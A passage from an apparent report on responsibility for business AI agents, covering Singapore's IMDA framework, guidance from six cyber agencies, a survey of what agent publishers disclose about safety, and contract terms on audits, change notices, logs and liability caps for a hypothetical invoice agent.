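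The court's attention to delegation may still matter to publishers. When an agent drafts payments for a clerk to approve, the customer still makes the decision. Once the agent releases money itself, its publisher will find it harder to argue that it only supplied a tool.

### Guidance from Singapore and the six cyber agencies

Governments have also published voluntary guidance on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the fullest account of responsibility in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, revised in May). IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, even when another company supplies them. It advises these organisations to set out the supplier's obligations in a contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

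IMDA also recommends dividing responsibility within the customer's organization. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore gives each use of an agent an owner, who is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and whether people oversee it. A separate team builds and monitors the software. For the invoice agent, the owner should be someone in finance.

Another case study comes from Dayos, a company that built an agent for its own IT requests. It sorted them by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it:

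| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets | Act without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate, so the example illustrates a method but doesn't show that the method is safe.

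IMDA would let an agent make payments with human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and recommend using agents for low-risk tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, these six agencies advise organisations to prioritise resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

The agencies also divide the work differently from Colon, addressing their advice on deploying and operating agents to vendors as well as to the organisations that use them. This suits a hosted agent like the invoice agent better, because its publisher runs the control software every day. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and assign responsibility for errors, but they don't say which company should bear a loss. They warn that fragmented logs can make it hard to explain an error or assign responsibility for it. That problem gets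 worse when another company's agent joins the task.

### What publishers disclose about safety

A customer that remains accountable needs to know what it is buying. Staufer and colleagues' index is the best survey of what publishers make public. From 95 candidates, the researchers chose 30 agents: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. They recorded 45 facts about each, as of 31 December 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies commented substantively on only four of the 30.

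Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, such as test results, protections and known incidents. For the 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and 135 of them had no public information:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Business platform | 69 of 104 | 66% |

Companies published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found documented outside testing for only three. Four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The customer can't learn from a report on the model how the invoice agent behaves with access to a mailbox and an accounting system.

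Security certificates were much more common, and only five agents had none. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, lists several for its Breeze agents and says an outside company tested their security, but it didn't publish the method or the results. Such certificates are useful evidence of how a company protects its systems, but certification generally doesn't involve testing whether an agent pays the right supplier.

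A publisher may have done testing that it hasn't made public, and a business customer can often get more information under a confidentiality agreement. The index also leaves out specialised products such as invoice agents, and some of the 30 companies may have published more since. It is still reason enough for a customer to ask for safety evidence before signing, rather than expect to find it on the publisher's website.

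### What the contract has to settle

For ordinary business losses, the contract matters more than any of these laws. IMDA suggests that it cover security, performance guarantees and data protection. Software negotiations usually also cover audits, changes, records and a limit on the publisher's liability.

| Term | The publisher's case | The customer's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit rights | Forty separate inspections would be expensive and could expose other customers' data; one independent report should do | A general security report doesn't test this agent with these permissions |
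| Notice of changes | Security fixes can't wait, and holding back 40 customers on different versions creates its own risks | A new model can defeat a payment limit overnight, so the customer needs time to test |
| Logs | Full traces reveal prompts and cost money to store | Without them, the customer can't prove what went wrong |
| Liability cap | Losses could far exceed the price, and no insurer would cover an unlimited sum | A refund of the fees doesn't replace a stolen payment |

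The GDPR strengthens the customer's position on audits by requiring processors to allow them and to provide the information needed to show compliance. Many publishers offer an independent auditor's report first. A reasonable compromise is for the customer to accept that report in normal years and for the publisher to allow a direct inspection after a serious incident.

The publisher could give 30 days' notice of a new model and provide a test version, except for urgent security fixes. The contract could also make the publisher pay for losses from a change it didn't announce. That would settle the split payment without an argument over who should have foreseen it.

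Liability caps are harder because the two companies face different risks. Software contracts often cap the publisher's liability at one year's fees, sometimes with a higher cap for data breaches. Suppose each customer pays £12,000 a year and a stolen credential costs each of them £50,000:

total losses: 40 × £50,000 = £2,000,000

most the publisher would pay: 40 × £12,000 = £480,000

The customers would bear £1.52 million of a loss that began in the publisher's systems. But without a cap, the same theft could bankrupt the publisher, and the customers might then recover even less. A higher cap for stolen credentials, backed by insurance that the publisher has to prove it holds, is better for both sides than unlimited liability that the publisher can't afford.

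The cap binds only the companies that signed the contract. It doesn't stop the 25 employees from claiming compensation for the salary leak, or a regulator from fining either company.

A customer with 30 employees will probably have to accept the publisher's standard terms, but it can still decide how much the agent can lose. If the publisher will pay at most £12,000 in compensation, the customer can keep the agent's unsupervised payments well below that and give the agent access to only one mailbox.
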